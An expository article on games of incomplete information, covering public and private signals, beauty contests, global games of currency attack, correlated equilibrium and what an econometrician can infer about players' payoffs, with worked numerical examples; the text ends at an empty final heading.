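# Public and private signals in games of incomplete information, and what an outside observer can learn about players' payoffs

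## What makes a signal public or private?

A game of incomplete information models people or firms that must act without knowing everything that affects their payoffs. For example, two retailers may consider opening a store in the same town without knowing how much its residents will spend, or bidders at an auction may not know whether a painting is a copy. Each player has some evidence, called a signal, and must guess what the others will do based on theirs. John Harsanyi gave economists a standard way to analyse such games in three papers published in 1967 and 1968, and they have since applied it to oligopoly, auctions, voting and many other subjects.

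Economists often want to infer players' payoffs from data on their choices, for example how much profit a firm loses when a rival opens next door. The inference depends on what the players knew when they chose, and economists rarely have a record of that.

### The basic game and the information structure

In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) divide a game of incomplete information into two parts. The basic game consists of the players' possible actions, their payoffs, the possible states and a common prior. The state, θ, is the uncertain quantity on which payoffs depend, and the common prior is the probabilities that all players assign to the states before anyone learns anything. The information structure consists of the signals the players can receive and the joint distribution of those signals with the state.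 This separation lets an analyst hold payoffs fixed and vary only what each player knows.

Suppose two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing. Demand is either high or low, and both firms initially think the two are equally likely. With high demand, a firm earns 4 if it enters alone and 1 if its rival also enters. With low demand, it loses 2 if it enters alone and 5 if its rival also enters. This fully describes the basic game, but it is not enough to determine what the firms will do.

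Economists usually look for a Bayes Nash equilibrium in these games. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal a player might receive. Strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium if no player could expect to do better with a different action, given the common prior, their own signal and the other players' strategies.

Suppose two firms' payoffs stay fixed while we vary who sees a survey that reveals demand. If both firms see it, each enters when demand is high, because it earns at least 1 whatever its rival does, and stays out when demand is low. If only firm 1 sees it, and firm 2 knows this, firm 1 behaves as before. By entering, firm 2 would earn 1 when demand is high, since firm 1 would enter too, and lose 2 when demand is low, since it would be alone. The average is −0.5, so firm 2 stays out. If neither firm sees the survey, a lone entrant expects to earn 1, but if both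 enter, each expects to lose 2. In one equilibrium only firm 1 enters, in another only firm 2 does, and in a third each firm enters with probability one third.

*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2022) considers a similar range of cases for the entry decisions of McDonald's and Burger King in the United States. The state is a pair of payoff shocks, one for each firm. A payoff shock is the part of a firm's payoff that the observer does not see. Both firms know both shocks under complete information, while each knows only its own under private information. Koh also considers a case in which one firm knows its own shock and its rival knows neither, and a case in which neither firm knows either shock. Most earlier empirical work assumed either complete or private information. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) points out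 that firms know their own profits exactly under either assumption, and instead models firms that must pay for a signal about their profits.

### Who sees what

A public signal is seen by every player, and every player knows that the others see it too. A private signal is seen by only one player. In the model in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013), player *i* sees a private signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, and everyone sees a public signal y = θ + ε. The noise terms are independent of one another and of the state θ. When the public signal is too high, everyone who relies on it errs in the same direction. Errors in private signals differ from player to player and tend to cancel out in a large population. This is why Bergemann and Morris (2019) find, in *Information Design*, that someone who wants the players' actions to match perfectly should inform them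 publicly, and otherwise privately.

A signal is public if the players all know it, even if it is hidden from the observer, meaning the econometrician or analyst who studies the game from outside. Rural grocery stores, the subject of *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2013), are an example. Everyone in the trade may know which store has the best site in town, what the zoning rules allow and what local people like to eat, even if none of this appears in a researcher's data. Each owner also knows things that competitors do not, such as how capable the store's management is. The table adds a laboratory example because observers seldom see private signals outside the laboratory.

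| | The observer sees it | The observer does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **All players see it (public)** | The town's population | Which store has the prime site |
| **One player sees it (private)** | A number that an experimenter shows to one subject and records | The ability of a store's manager |

Econometricians call recorded characteristics, such as population or a firm's age, covariates. The entries in the right-hand column cause the difficulty because they affect the players' actions but are not themselves recorded in the data. Some information fits neither row, such as information that only a subgroup of players shares. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019) mention this case in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, but their model, like most in applied work, allows only for information known to every player or to just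 one.

Signals can also be payoff-relevant, meaning that they carry information about payoffs, or payoff-irrelevant, in which case they may still help a player predict what the others will do. In the entry game without a survey, a rumour in the trade press that firm 1 is about to enter could determine which firm enters, even if the rumour has nothing to do with demand, provided both firms have read it and each expects the other to act on it. Aguirregabiria and Mira call payoff-irrelevant signals by their traditional name, sunspots, and illustrate them with a school class. Pupils and teacher each choose how hard to work, and effort is more worthwhile when others make an effort too. Two classes with the same teaching and facilities and equally able pupils can still settle into different levels of effort because some innocuous feature of the class shaped what everyone expected of the others.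 A researcher who compares the two classes may mistakenly attribute the difference to an unrecorded merit of the teacher.

The study of auctions further distinguishes private values, where each player's signal concerns that player's own payoff, from common values, where all signals concern a single state that matters to everyone. Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, use the sale of art and antiques to show how the difference affects behaviour. If a bidder just wants a chair for the dining room, an expert's opinion of it is irrelevant. If the chair's worth depends on whether it is genuine, the expert's bid is evidence, and a bidder who sees it should revise their own valuation. Even in a sealed-bid auction, where nobody sees the other bids in time, a bidder should consider what winning would imply about those bids. The terms are a little awkward because a private signal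 can concern a common value, as Firm 1's survey of demand does. Managerial ability, which affects only the profits of the firm that has it, belongs with private values.

### The observer's problem

Game theory derives a distribution of actions from payoffs and an information structure. An observer who has the distribution of actions and wants to learn the payoffs has to work backwards. Bergemann and Morris (2013) describe identification in these terms, and add that the information structure is very hard to observe because it is in the players' minds and may have no visible counterpart.

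How much the observer can recover depends partly on the data, and observers differ a good deal in what they have:

- Some see actions only, such as which firms operate in which towns.
- Many see actions together with covariates. Grieco has entry and exit by rural grocers between 1998 and 2002, along with characteristics of the stores and their markets.
- A few see actions together with the realised state, for instance firms' output decisions and the level of demand that later materialised.

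Even with data on the state, an observer may not be able to tell how accurate a player's signal is. Miyashita (2024), in *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, considers an observer who finds that a player's action is highly correlated with the state. The player may have an accurate signal, or may know rather little but have good reason to act in step with others who are better informed. The observer does not know how much each explanation contributes to the correlation.

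In the entry game, an observer who mistakes a private signal for a public one can misjudge firm 2's payoffs. When only firm 1 sees the survey, it enters if demand is high and stays out if demand is low, while firm 2 never enters. An observer who records actions and realised demand in many such markets, and assumes both firms knew demand, will conclude that firm 2 would lose money by sharing a high-demand market. In fact, firm 2 would have earned 1, but it stayed out because it could not tell whether demand was high.

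This kind of error matters most for counterfactuals, which are predictions of play after the payoffs have changed. Suppose every entrant receives a subsidy of 0.6. Firm 2 now expects to gain 0.1 from entering, so it enters every market, including the low-demand ones where it will be alone and lose money. An observer who assumed that firm 2 had the survey would not have predicted this, even if accounts showed that a lone entrant loses 2 when demand is low.

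Econometricians describe how far the inversion succeeds using the identified set, which contains all parameter values consistent with the distribution of the data. If the set contains a single value, the parameters are point identified. The definition sets aside sampling error by assuming that the observer knows the distribution exactly, as if from an unlimited number of markets, so more data of the same kind will not shrink the set.

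In the entry game, firm 2 would earn D by sharing a high-demand market and L by being alone in a low-demand one. An observer who rightly believes that only firm 1 saw the survey can infer from firm 2's absence that the average of D and L is not positive, so D + L ≤ 0. The true pair, D = 1 and L = −2, satisfies this, but so do other pairs, such as −1 and −2 or 3 and −10. An observer who wrongly believes that both firms saw the survey infers that D ≤ 0 and L ≤ 0. This seems more informative because it allows fewer pairs, but it excludes the true one.

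The observer could not detect the mistake from these data, though sometimes it is possible to do so. Koh finds that popular assumptions about what McDonald's and Burger King knew can leave no parameter values that fit the observed pattern of entry. With no assumption about their information, the set of values that fit is too large to be of much use.

Covariates can narrow the set, especially when they satisfy an exclusion restriction, which in a game means that some variable shifts one player's payoff and has no direct effect on the others' payoffs. Suppose a cost falls on firm 1 alone and firm 2 can see it. When the cost is higher, firm 1 is less likely to enter. If firm 2 then enters more often, it must be responding to the change in firm 1's behaviour, since nothing else that affects its profits has changed. The size of the response is evidence of how much competition hurts firm 2. A town's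 population does not satisfy the restriction because it raises both firms' profits, so an observer who sees more entry in larger towns cannot separate the effect of a bigger market from the firms' reactions to each other.

Jeong says that the exclusion restriction is not a strong assumption, and many empirical studies of entry rely on it. Its plausibility still depends on the variable. For example, a local wage violates the restriction if both firms hire from the same pool of workers.

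Grieco shows that an observer can also use a variable of this kind to learn something about what the firms knew. If firm 2 knows exactly what firm 1 will do, firm 1's costs should not help the observer predict firm 2's choice after accounting for firm 1's actual decision. If firm 2 can only form an expectation, firm 1's costs will affect firm 2's choice directly, because firm 2 bases that expectation partly on them.

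### The electronic mail game

A signal is public if all players see it and all know that they all see it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example of how much the second condition matters.

Two players each choose A or B. In the more likely state, *a*, they gain if both choose A. In the other state, *b*, they gain if both choose B. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses more than that gain, but a player who chooses A never loses anything. Only player 1 learns the state. If it is *b*, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

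Suppose that player 1 chooses A in state *a*, as seems natural. If player 2 receives no message, state *a* is by far the most likely explanation, so player 2 also chooses A. Now suppose the state is *b*, and player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has a probability of 1%, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 1%, or 0.99%. The probability that player 2 has heard nothing and will choose A is therefore about 50.3%. Since the possible loss from B exceeds the possible gain, player 1 chooses A too, despite knowing that the state is *b*. Player 2, after sending one reply and hearing nothing further, faces the same calculation about player 1. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so both players choose A however many messages they have exchanged.

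If a public signal revealed the state, the players could both choose B in state *b* and collect the gain. But even after twenty messages, when both know the state, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many more levels, in equilibrium they act as if the first message had never arrived.

Later work has tested how far this depends on the details. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result survives more realistic message timing and the addition of more players. By contrast, *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a mediator who informs both players on equal terms, which lets them coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action as long as messages fail rarely enough. So the outcome can depend on how the news reaches the players. If both players chose A when B would have been better for them, an observer who recorded only the state and their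 actions could not tell whether they disliked B, did not know the state, or knew it but doubted each other.

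## How does a public signal change what players do?

In the electronic mail game, player 1 may know the state but still act out of concern that player 2 has not learned it. Most games are less extreme. Firms and investors usually have some shared and some private information, and they must decide how much to rely on each.

Economists often study this choice in linear-quadratic games, where payoffs are quadratic functions of the actions and the state. Each player's best action is then a linear function of what they expect, so one can solve for the equilibrium by hand.

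### Weighing the two signals

Take a population so large that no single player affects the average. Each player chooses a number *a*, such as a level of output or investment, and *A* is the average of these numbers. Bergemann and Morris write a player's best action as

a = rE[A] + sE[θ] + k

where E stands for the player's expectation given their signals. The interaction parameter r measures how strongly the best action moves with the average action of others, s measures how strongly it moves with the state, and k is a constant.

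Actions are complements if r is positive, as when an investment pays more when others invest more, and substitutes if r is negative. For example, suppose producers sell at a price of sθ + rA + k, where θ is the strength of demand and r is negative because extra output lowers the price. If producing *a* units costs a²/2, each producer expands until its marginal cost, *a*, equals the expected price, which gives the equation above. The parameter r must be less than 1, since otherwise the players' reactions to one another would not converge.

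The private signal x = θ + εᵢ and the public signal y = θ + ε are as before, with normally distributed noise. Before seeing them, everyone believes that θ is normally distributed with mean μ and precision τθ, where precision is one divided by the variance. Let τ = τθ + τx + τy. A player's best estimate of the state weights each piece of information by its precision:

E[θ] = (τx·x + τy·y + τθ·μ) / τ

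To find an equilibrium, suppose that everyone follows a linear rule, a = α₀ + αx·x + αy·y, and look for weights that make this rule a best response to itself. The private noise cancels out in a large population, so the average action is A = α₀ + αx·θ + αy·y. A player knows y but has to estimate θ. Substituting the player's expectation of A into the best response gives

a = k + rα₀ + rαy·y + (s + rαx)E[θ]

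The private signal enters this expression only through E[θ], where its weight is τx/τ. So αx = (s + rαx)τx/τ, which rearranges to

αx = sτx / (τ − rτx)

The public signal enters twice. It helps the player estimate θ, and it also moves everyone else's action directly, which is the term rαy·y. So αy = rαy + (s + rαx)τy/τ, which gives

αy = (s / (1 − r)) · τy / (τ − rτx)

Dividing one weight by the other leaves a simple ratio:

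αy/αx = τy / (τx(1 − r))

If r is zero, players care only about the state, so they weight each signal by its precision, whether it is public or private. If r is positive, 1 − r is less than 1, and players give the public signal more weight than its precision warrants because it is the better guide to what others will do. If r is negative, they give the extra weight to the private signal. For example, a producer who reads a public forecast of strong demand knows that competitors have read it too and will expand, pushing down the price. A private indication of strong demand is worth more because fewer rivals will act on it.

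*Quadratic Games* (Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky, 2018) shows that a game of this type with finitely many possible signals almost always has exactly one equilibrium, however the players' signals overlap. With normally distributed signals, which can take infinitely many values, there is almost always exactly one linear equilibrium.

### A numerical example

Game A is the case where r = 0.5, s = 0.5, k = 0, the prior mean is 0, and the prior and both signals each have a precision of 1. Then τ = 3 and τ − rτx = 2.5, so the weight on the private signal is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and the weight on the public signal is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Players respond twice as much to the public signal as to the private one, even though the two are equally accurate.

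If s equals 1 − r, players who knew the state would choose a = θ for every value of r. Under this condition, the private and public signals each get a weight of one third when r = 0. When r = −0.5, the weight on the private signal rises to 0.43 and the weight on the public one falls to 0.29.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) traces the public signal's extra weight to players' expectations of one another's expectations. In Game A, a player estimates the state as x/3 + y/3. The player's estimate of the others' average estimate is x/9 + 4y/9, because the others have also seen y but not x. One level further up, the estimate is x/27 + 13y/27. At each level the weight on the private signal falls by two thirds, while the weight on the public signal approaches one half, the weight it would get from someone who had seen only y. The equilibrium action is a weighted average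 of all these estimates, with a weight of one half on the player's own estimate of the state, a quarter on the estimate of others' estimates, an eighth on the next, and so on. The sum is again 0.2x + 0.4y.

Since both signals consist of the state plus noise, an action in Game A equals 0.6θ + 0.2εᵢ + 0.4ε. The state and both noise terms have a variance of 1, so the moments follow directly:

- The variance of an action is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.56.
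- The variance of the average action is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, because the private noise cancels out. This is also the covariance between any two players' actions.
- The covariance between an action and the state is 0.6.

The correlation between two players' actions is therefore 0.52/0.56, or 13/14, and the squared correlation between an action and the state is 0.36/0.56, or 9/14. The players match one another much better than they match the state because they share the public signal's errors.

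If players knew the state θ, they would raise their actions by 1 when it rose by 1. In Game A they raise them by only 0.6 on average, because they cannot be sure that a high signal reflects a high state. Bergemann and Morris show that the mean action equals (k + sμ)/(1 − r) however precise the signals are, so an observer who knows only the mean action learns nothing about how well informed the players are.

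### More precise signals

The table changes one precision at a time and leaves the rest of Game A as it was.

| Private precision τx | Public precision τy | Correlation between two players' actions | Squared correlation of an action with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 (Game A) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
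| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Adding a public signal with a precision of only 0.25 raises the correlation between players' actions from 0.50 to 0.76 but hardly changes how well those actions track the state. Players rely on the signal because they all see it. Once their actions are nearly aligned, a more precise public signal mostly brings them closer to the state.

A better private signal brings players' actions closer to the state throughout, but at first it reduces the correlation between their actions. With no private information, they all do the same thing. As their private signals improve, players rely on them more, and their actions differ because each signal contains a different error. The correlation is lowest, at about 0.91, when the private precision is close to 3. Beyond that, it rises because the private errors are so small that all the actions are close to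 the state and therefore to one another. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern with a weaker interaction of r = 0.25.

An observer could not determine from either correlation alone how strongly the players care about matching each other. How much the observer can infer about r from such data depends on what the observer knows about the signals.

### Can a public signal do harm?

If players rely too heavily on a public signal, its errors do more damage than they should. Morris and Shin asked whether this damage could outweigh the benefit of the extra information. Their model is called a beauty contest after a comparison by John Maynard Keynes, who likened professional investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest.

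Each player wants to choose an action close to both the state and the actions of others, with weight 1 − r on matching the state and weight r, between 0 and 1, on matching others. This gives the best response above with s = 1 − r and k = 0. Players are rewarded for matching others only to the extent that they do it better than average, so these gains and losses cancel out across the population. Welfare therefore depends only on the average squared distance between actions and the state, and is higher when this is smaller.

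Morris and Shin also assume that players know nothing about the state before they see their signals. The average loss is then

[τy + (1 − r)²τx] / [τy + (1 − r)τx]²

Suppose that r = 0.75 and the private signal has a precision of 1. Without a public signal, everyone acts on their private signal and the average loss is 1. Suppose players also see a public signal with a precision of 1/8, or a noise variance of 8. If they weighted the two signals by precision, they would give the public one a weight of 1/9, and the loss would fall to 0.89. In equilibrium, they give it a weight of 1/3, and the loss is (1/3)² × 8 + (2/3)² × 1, or about 1.33, which is higher than without the public signal.

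Each player in this example is making the best response to the others. Given how much the others rely on the public signal, a player who relied on it less would lose more by acting further from the others' actions than they would gain by acting closer to the state.

A slightly more precise public signal lowers welfare if τy/τx is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is possible only if r is greater than 0.5. In Game A, r is exactly 0.5, so its players would always benefit from a more precise public signal if they had these payoffs. More precise private signals always raise welfare, and so do more precise public signals when players have no private information.

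Morris and Shin took the result as a reason for official bodies to be careful about publishing noisy figures. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly reporting of its trade balance because the noisy monthly figures were thought to make financial markets too volatile.

In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on their article, Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but argued that the harmful case is very unlikely. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75. Making the public signal more precise can therefore do harm only if its noise has more than eight times the variance of the noise in a private signal. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any individual investor, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts have been more accurate than private ones. He also found that having a public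 signal is better than having none whenever its precision exceeds (2r − 1)τx. This threshold is one half in the example above, and it is always lower than the precision of the private signal.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the threshold can still be high when r is close to 1. With r = 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as the private signal. Their main concern was the assumption that players' private errors are unrelated. If a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold, everyone's private signal may contain part of the same error, and a central bank that learns about the economy from the market may pick up that error too.

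In their example with two players and r = 0.5, the bank has one signal that contains the shared error and one that does not. It can publish its best estimate from both, or ignore the contaminated signal and publish a less accurate estimate. If the shared error affects the bank's signal twice as much as it affects the players', publishing the best estimate produces an average loss of 0.39, and publishing the less accurate one produces an average loss of 0.35. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the error affects the bank and the players equally, as it would if the bank averaged private signals. The loss from publishing the best estimate is then 0.20, so the bank should publish it.

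Svensson's argument seems decisive for the original model, in which all the errors are independent, but the answer is less clear once the model changes. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act directly on its information as well as announce it, and find that announcing it is then always undesirable. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* instead considers players who reason only a few steps about one another, as subjects in experiments tend to do. Public information always raises welfare in the Morris–Shin model if players reason this way, because they stop before they reach the higher-order expectations that depend almost entirely on the public signal.

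### The value of coordination

The beauty contest is also unusual in that society gains nothing when players match one another. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a wider class of linear-quadratic games, where society may or may not gain from matching. They compare the equilibrium with the rule for using signals that players would choose if they could agree on one beforehand, knowing they could not share their private signals later.

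Imperfect information causes two kinds of error, volatility and dispersion. Volatility is the variance of the gap between the average action and the action everyone would take if they knew the state. Dispersion is the variance of individual actions around the average. In Game A, volatility is 0.32 and dispersion is 0.04. If the players weighted their signals by precision alone, volatility would be 0.22 and dispersion 0.11. The wish to coordinate therefore makes players' actions more alike but the average action less accurate. Whether this raises or lowers welfare depends on how much each kind of error reduces it.

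Angeletos and Pavan express the answer as an optimal degree of coordination, which is the value of r that a planner would like the players to act on. In the beauty contest, volatility and dispersion are equally harmful, so the planner wants players to act as if r were zero. In an investment example, each investor earns a return of (1 − r)θ + rA per unit invested and pays a cost of a²/2 to invest a units, with r between 0 and 0.5. The best response is (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[A], as in the beauty contest. But each investor's spending also raises the others' returns, which none of them takes into account, and the optimal degree of coordination is 2r.

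Suppose that r = 0.4 in both the beauty contest and the investment game, and that players receive the same signals in each. They then choose the same actions. A planner would prefer them to act as if r were 0 in the beauty contest, where they rely too much on the public signal, and as if r were 0.8 in the investment game, where they rely on it too little. An observer could not tell the games apart even with unlimited data on actions, states and signals, because the payoffs differ only in a part that does not affect any player's own choice.

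Angeletos and Pavan also separate two effects of new information. It makes players' estimates of the state more accurate, and it changes how correlated their errors are. A more precise public signal raises that correlation, and a more precise private signal lowers it. If players would do what is best for society once they knew the state, greater accuracy can only help, so any harm must come from the change in correlation.

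This allows them to say when public information is safe:

- In the investment example, it always raises welfare because coordination is worth more to society than to the individual investor.
- Among small competitive producers whose outputs are substitutes, players rely on private information to just the right extent. Both kinds of information raise welfare.
- Among many small firms that compete on price, better shared information always raises total profits. This need not be so if they compete on quantity.

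In other economies, players would choose badly even if they knew the state. In one of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, the private return on investment differs from the social return because of a distortion that varies over time. If the distortion is large enough, information about it lowers welfare, whether public or private, because it helps investors respond to something they should ignore. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that this possibility has received too little attention in the debate about central banks, compared with coordination.

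### When a public signal allows more than one equilibrium

In the games so far, players could adjust their actions by small amounts, but many decisions are binary. Speculators choose whether to attack a currency, and depositors choose whether to withdraw their savings. When such choices are complements, a public signal can have a more drastic effect, because it may allow several equilibria where there would otherwise be one.

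Economists study this question using global games, which are coordination games where each player has a slightly different view of the state. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) sets out a standard version called a regime-change game. Many speculators each decide whether to attack a currency peg. The state θ is the strength of the peg, and the peg collapses if the fraction of speculators who attack is greater than θ. Attacking costs c, between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the peg collapses. A speculator who does not attack gets nothing.

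If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone attacks and the peg collapses, and another in which nobody attacks and it survives. Now suppose that speculators learn about θ only from a private signal x, whose noise has standard deviation σx, and a public signal y, whose noise has standard deviation σy. Consider equilibria in which a speculator attacks if x is below some cutoff x\*, and the peg collapses if θ is below some threshold θ\*.

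Two conditions determine these numbers. When θ is exactly at the threshold, the fraction attacking must equal θ\*. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, this means that Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σx) = θ\*, or

x\* = θ\* + σx·Φ⁻¹(θ\*)

In addition, a speculator whose private signal is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so they must believe that the peg will collapse with probability c. Their estimate of θ is an average of x\* and y, weighted by precision. Substituting the first condition into the second leaves one equation for the threshold:

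Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − (σx/σy²)(θ\* − y) = √(1 + σx²/σy²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

The right-hand side does not depend on θ\*. If the left-hand side always rises with θ\*, the equation has exactly one solution. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is smallest at θ\* = 0.5, where it equals √(2π), or about 2.51. The left-hand side therefore always rises if σx/σy² is no greater than this. So the equilibrium is unique for every value of the public signal if and only if

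σx ≤ √(2π) · σy²

Morris and Shin first obtained this result in a 1999 working paper on the price of debt.

The condition holds when private signals are precise enough compared with the public one. Speculators then rely mainly on their own signals, and since these differ, they find it hard to predict what the others will do, so they cannot all count on an attack or all count on there being none. When the public signal is precise, they know that the others are looking at much the same evidence, and a shared expectation of either an attack or no attack can be self-fulfilling.

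Suppose c = 0.5, y = 0.5 and σx = 1. If σy is also 1, the ratio σx/σy² is 1 and the only threshold is 0.5, so pegs weaker than this collapse and stronger ones survive. If σy is 0.5, the ratio is 4, which exceeds 2.51, and there are three thresholds, at about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. Speculators attack only if their private signal is below a cutoff, which is about −1.85 for the lowest threshold and about 2.85 for the highest. Whether a speculator with a signal between these cutoffs should attack depends on what they expect the others to do.

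The condition guarantees a single equilibrium for every value of y. If it fails, some values of y still have only one. With σy = 0.5, there are three thresholds only if y is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Outside this range, the public news is good or bad enough that only one equilibrium remains.

As the private noise shrinks towards zero, the threshold approaches 1 − c and the public signal loses its influence. But if the noise is exactly zero, everyone knows θ, and both outcomes are possible again for any peg with θ between 0 and 1. As in the electronic mail game, a tiny departure from shared knowledge of the state changes what can happen in equilibrium.

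Angeletos and Werning question whether this limit is relevant to real crises, because it holds the precision of the public signal fixed, while much public information comes from the players themselves. Before Argentina's devaluation and default of 2001–2002, for instance, investors closely watched the forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits. Angeletos and Werning add a financial market in which speculators trade on their private signals before deciding whether to attack, and the market price acts as the public signal. When private signals improve, traders respond to them more strongly and the price reveals more about θ. Halving the standard deviation of the private noise cuts that of the noise in the price to a quarter, and so its variance to a sixteenth. The public signal improves fast enough to violate the condition, and several equilibria return when private noise is small.

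Whether there is one equilibrium or several makes a large difference to an observer trying to predict whether a peg will collapse. Suppose the observer knows the payoffs, the precisions and θ, but does not see y. When σx = σy = 1, the threshold is 0.5 if y is 0.5, but about 0.78 if y is 0. The observer therefore cannot be sure whether a peg with θ = 0.6 will collapse, but can calculate the probability because the distribution of y is known.

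In the case with three thresholds, even an observer who sees y cannot do this. Pegs weaker than 0.03 collapse and pegs stronger than 0.97 survive, but for pegs in between, the model doesn't say how likely each outcome is. If two countries have the same θ, the same public news and the same costs of attack, one peg may collapse while the other survives. As with the two school classes, an observer could mistake this for a difference in payoffs.

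## Do signals unrelated to payoffs matter?

When a currency peg could either survive or collapse in equilibrium, speculators might decide whether to attack it based on something unrelated to its strength, such as a newspaper headline. Signals that only one player sees can also affect play without conveying information about payoffs, and they can produce behaviour that no public signal could.

### Sunspots

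A sunspot here is a public signal unrelated to payoffs. After seeing one, the players face the same game as before, so they must play one of that game's equilibria. If the game has only one equilibrium, they play it whatever sunspot they see. If it has several, they can use the sunspot to choose among them.

In the currency game, an irrelevant headline has no effect when there is only one threshold. In the example with three thresholds, speculators might use the lowest after one headline and the highest after another. A peg with a strength of 0.3 would survive in the first case and collapse in the second.

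A sunspot can raise the players' expected payoffs even though it carries no information about payoffs. In the entry game without a survey, suppose both firms read a trade paper that names one of them at random, and only the named firm enters. Each firm then earns 0.5 on average. Without the paper, in the only equilibrium that treats the firms alike, each enters with probability one third and earns zero on average.

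### Private recommendations

In 1974, Robert Aumann showed that players can sometimes do better still if each sees only part of a random signal. In his best-known example, two players each choose a cautious action, C, or a bold action, B. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

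Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In two equilibria, one player is bold (B) and the other cautious (C). In a third, each chooses C with probability 2/3. This makes the other player indifferent, since C earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 and B earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3.

If the players observe only a public sunspot, their expected payoffs are a weighted average of the payoffs in these three equilibria. The players' payoffs add up to 9 in each of the first two equilibria and to 28/3 in the third, so a sunspot cannot raise the total above 28/3. In a symmetric outcome, each player gets at most 14/3, or about 4.67. Tossing a coin to decide who will be bold gives each player 4.5.

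Suppose that a mediator picks (C, C), (C, B) or (B, C), each with probability one third, and privately tells each player only their own action. A player told B knows that the mediator told the other player C, so playing B earns 7 and playing C would earn 6. A player told C thinks the other player is equally likely to have been told C or B, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and switching to B would earn 7/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

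The recommendations work because they are private. If the mediator announced (C, C) to both players, each would switch to B. A player who hears only "C" knows that the other player might be bold. The mediator can do slightly better by choosing (C, C) half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time, which gives each player 5.25. A player told C is indifferent between obeying and switching, so if (C, C) were any more likely, players told C would disobey.

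Aumann called a distribution of actions that players would obey in this way a correlated equilibrium. The players don't need an actual mediator, since any private signals with the right correlation would have the same effect.

An observer who knew the payoffs and saw many pairs of players could tell that these players had more than public sunspots. With public sunspots alone, players are both cautious or both bold only when they play the third equilibrium, in which they are both cautious 4/9 of the time and both bold 1/9 of the time. They are therefore both cautious four times as often as they are both bold, however often they play each equilibrium. Under the mediator's recommendations, they are both cautious a third of the time and never both bold. An observer who did not know the payoffs would find these frequencies harder to interpret, because different pairs might have been playing different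 games.

Private signals of this kind make new outcomes possible but do not rule out any old ones, because players who all know the payoffs can always ignore the signals and play any equilibrium of the original game (Whitmeyer 2026, *What it is to Obey*). Whitmeyer also describes recommendations, based on earlier work by Ray, that players could either follow or systematically defy, and the same recommendations have this property in Aumann's game. The mediator picks (B, B) with probability 1/8, and (B, C) and (C, B) with probability 7/16 each. In one equilibrium both players obey and are both bold an eighth of the time, while in another they both do the opposite of what they are told and are both cautious an eighth of the time. Even an observer who saw the recommendations could not be sure what the players would do.

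### Learning about other players' signals

Everyone in Aumann's game knows the payoffs. When players are uncertain about the state, a player may learn nothing new about the state from a signal but still use it to predict the other players' signals. In the electronic mail game, for example, player 1 knows the state from the start, and learns from player 2's confirmations only about what player 2 knows.

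In a version of Game A with two players and no public signal, each player responds to the other's action rather than to an average. A player with signal x estimates the state as x/2 and, in equilibrium, chooses x/3.

Suppose that player 1 also learns ε₂, the error in player 2's signal, and that player 2 knows this. A firm might, for instance, discover that its rival's forecaster is too optimistic. The error is independent of the state and of player 1's own signal, so player 1's estimate of the state does not change. But the equilibrium actions become approximately

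a₁ = 0.35x₁ + 0.19ε₂ and a₂ = 0.38x₂

Player 1 chooses a higher action when the error in player 2's signal, ε₂, is positive, because player 2 will act on that signal. Player 2 also responds more strongly to the signal than before, expecting player 1's action to move in the same direction as any error in it. An observer who saw player 1 respond to ε₂ might wrongly conclude that ε₂ affected player 1's payoff.

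### Why equal beliefs need not lead to equal play

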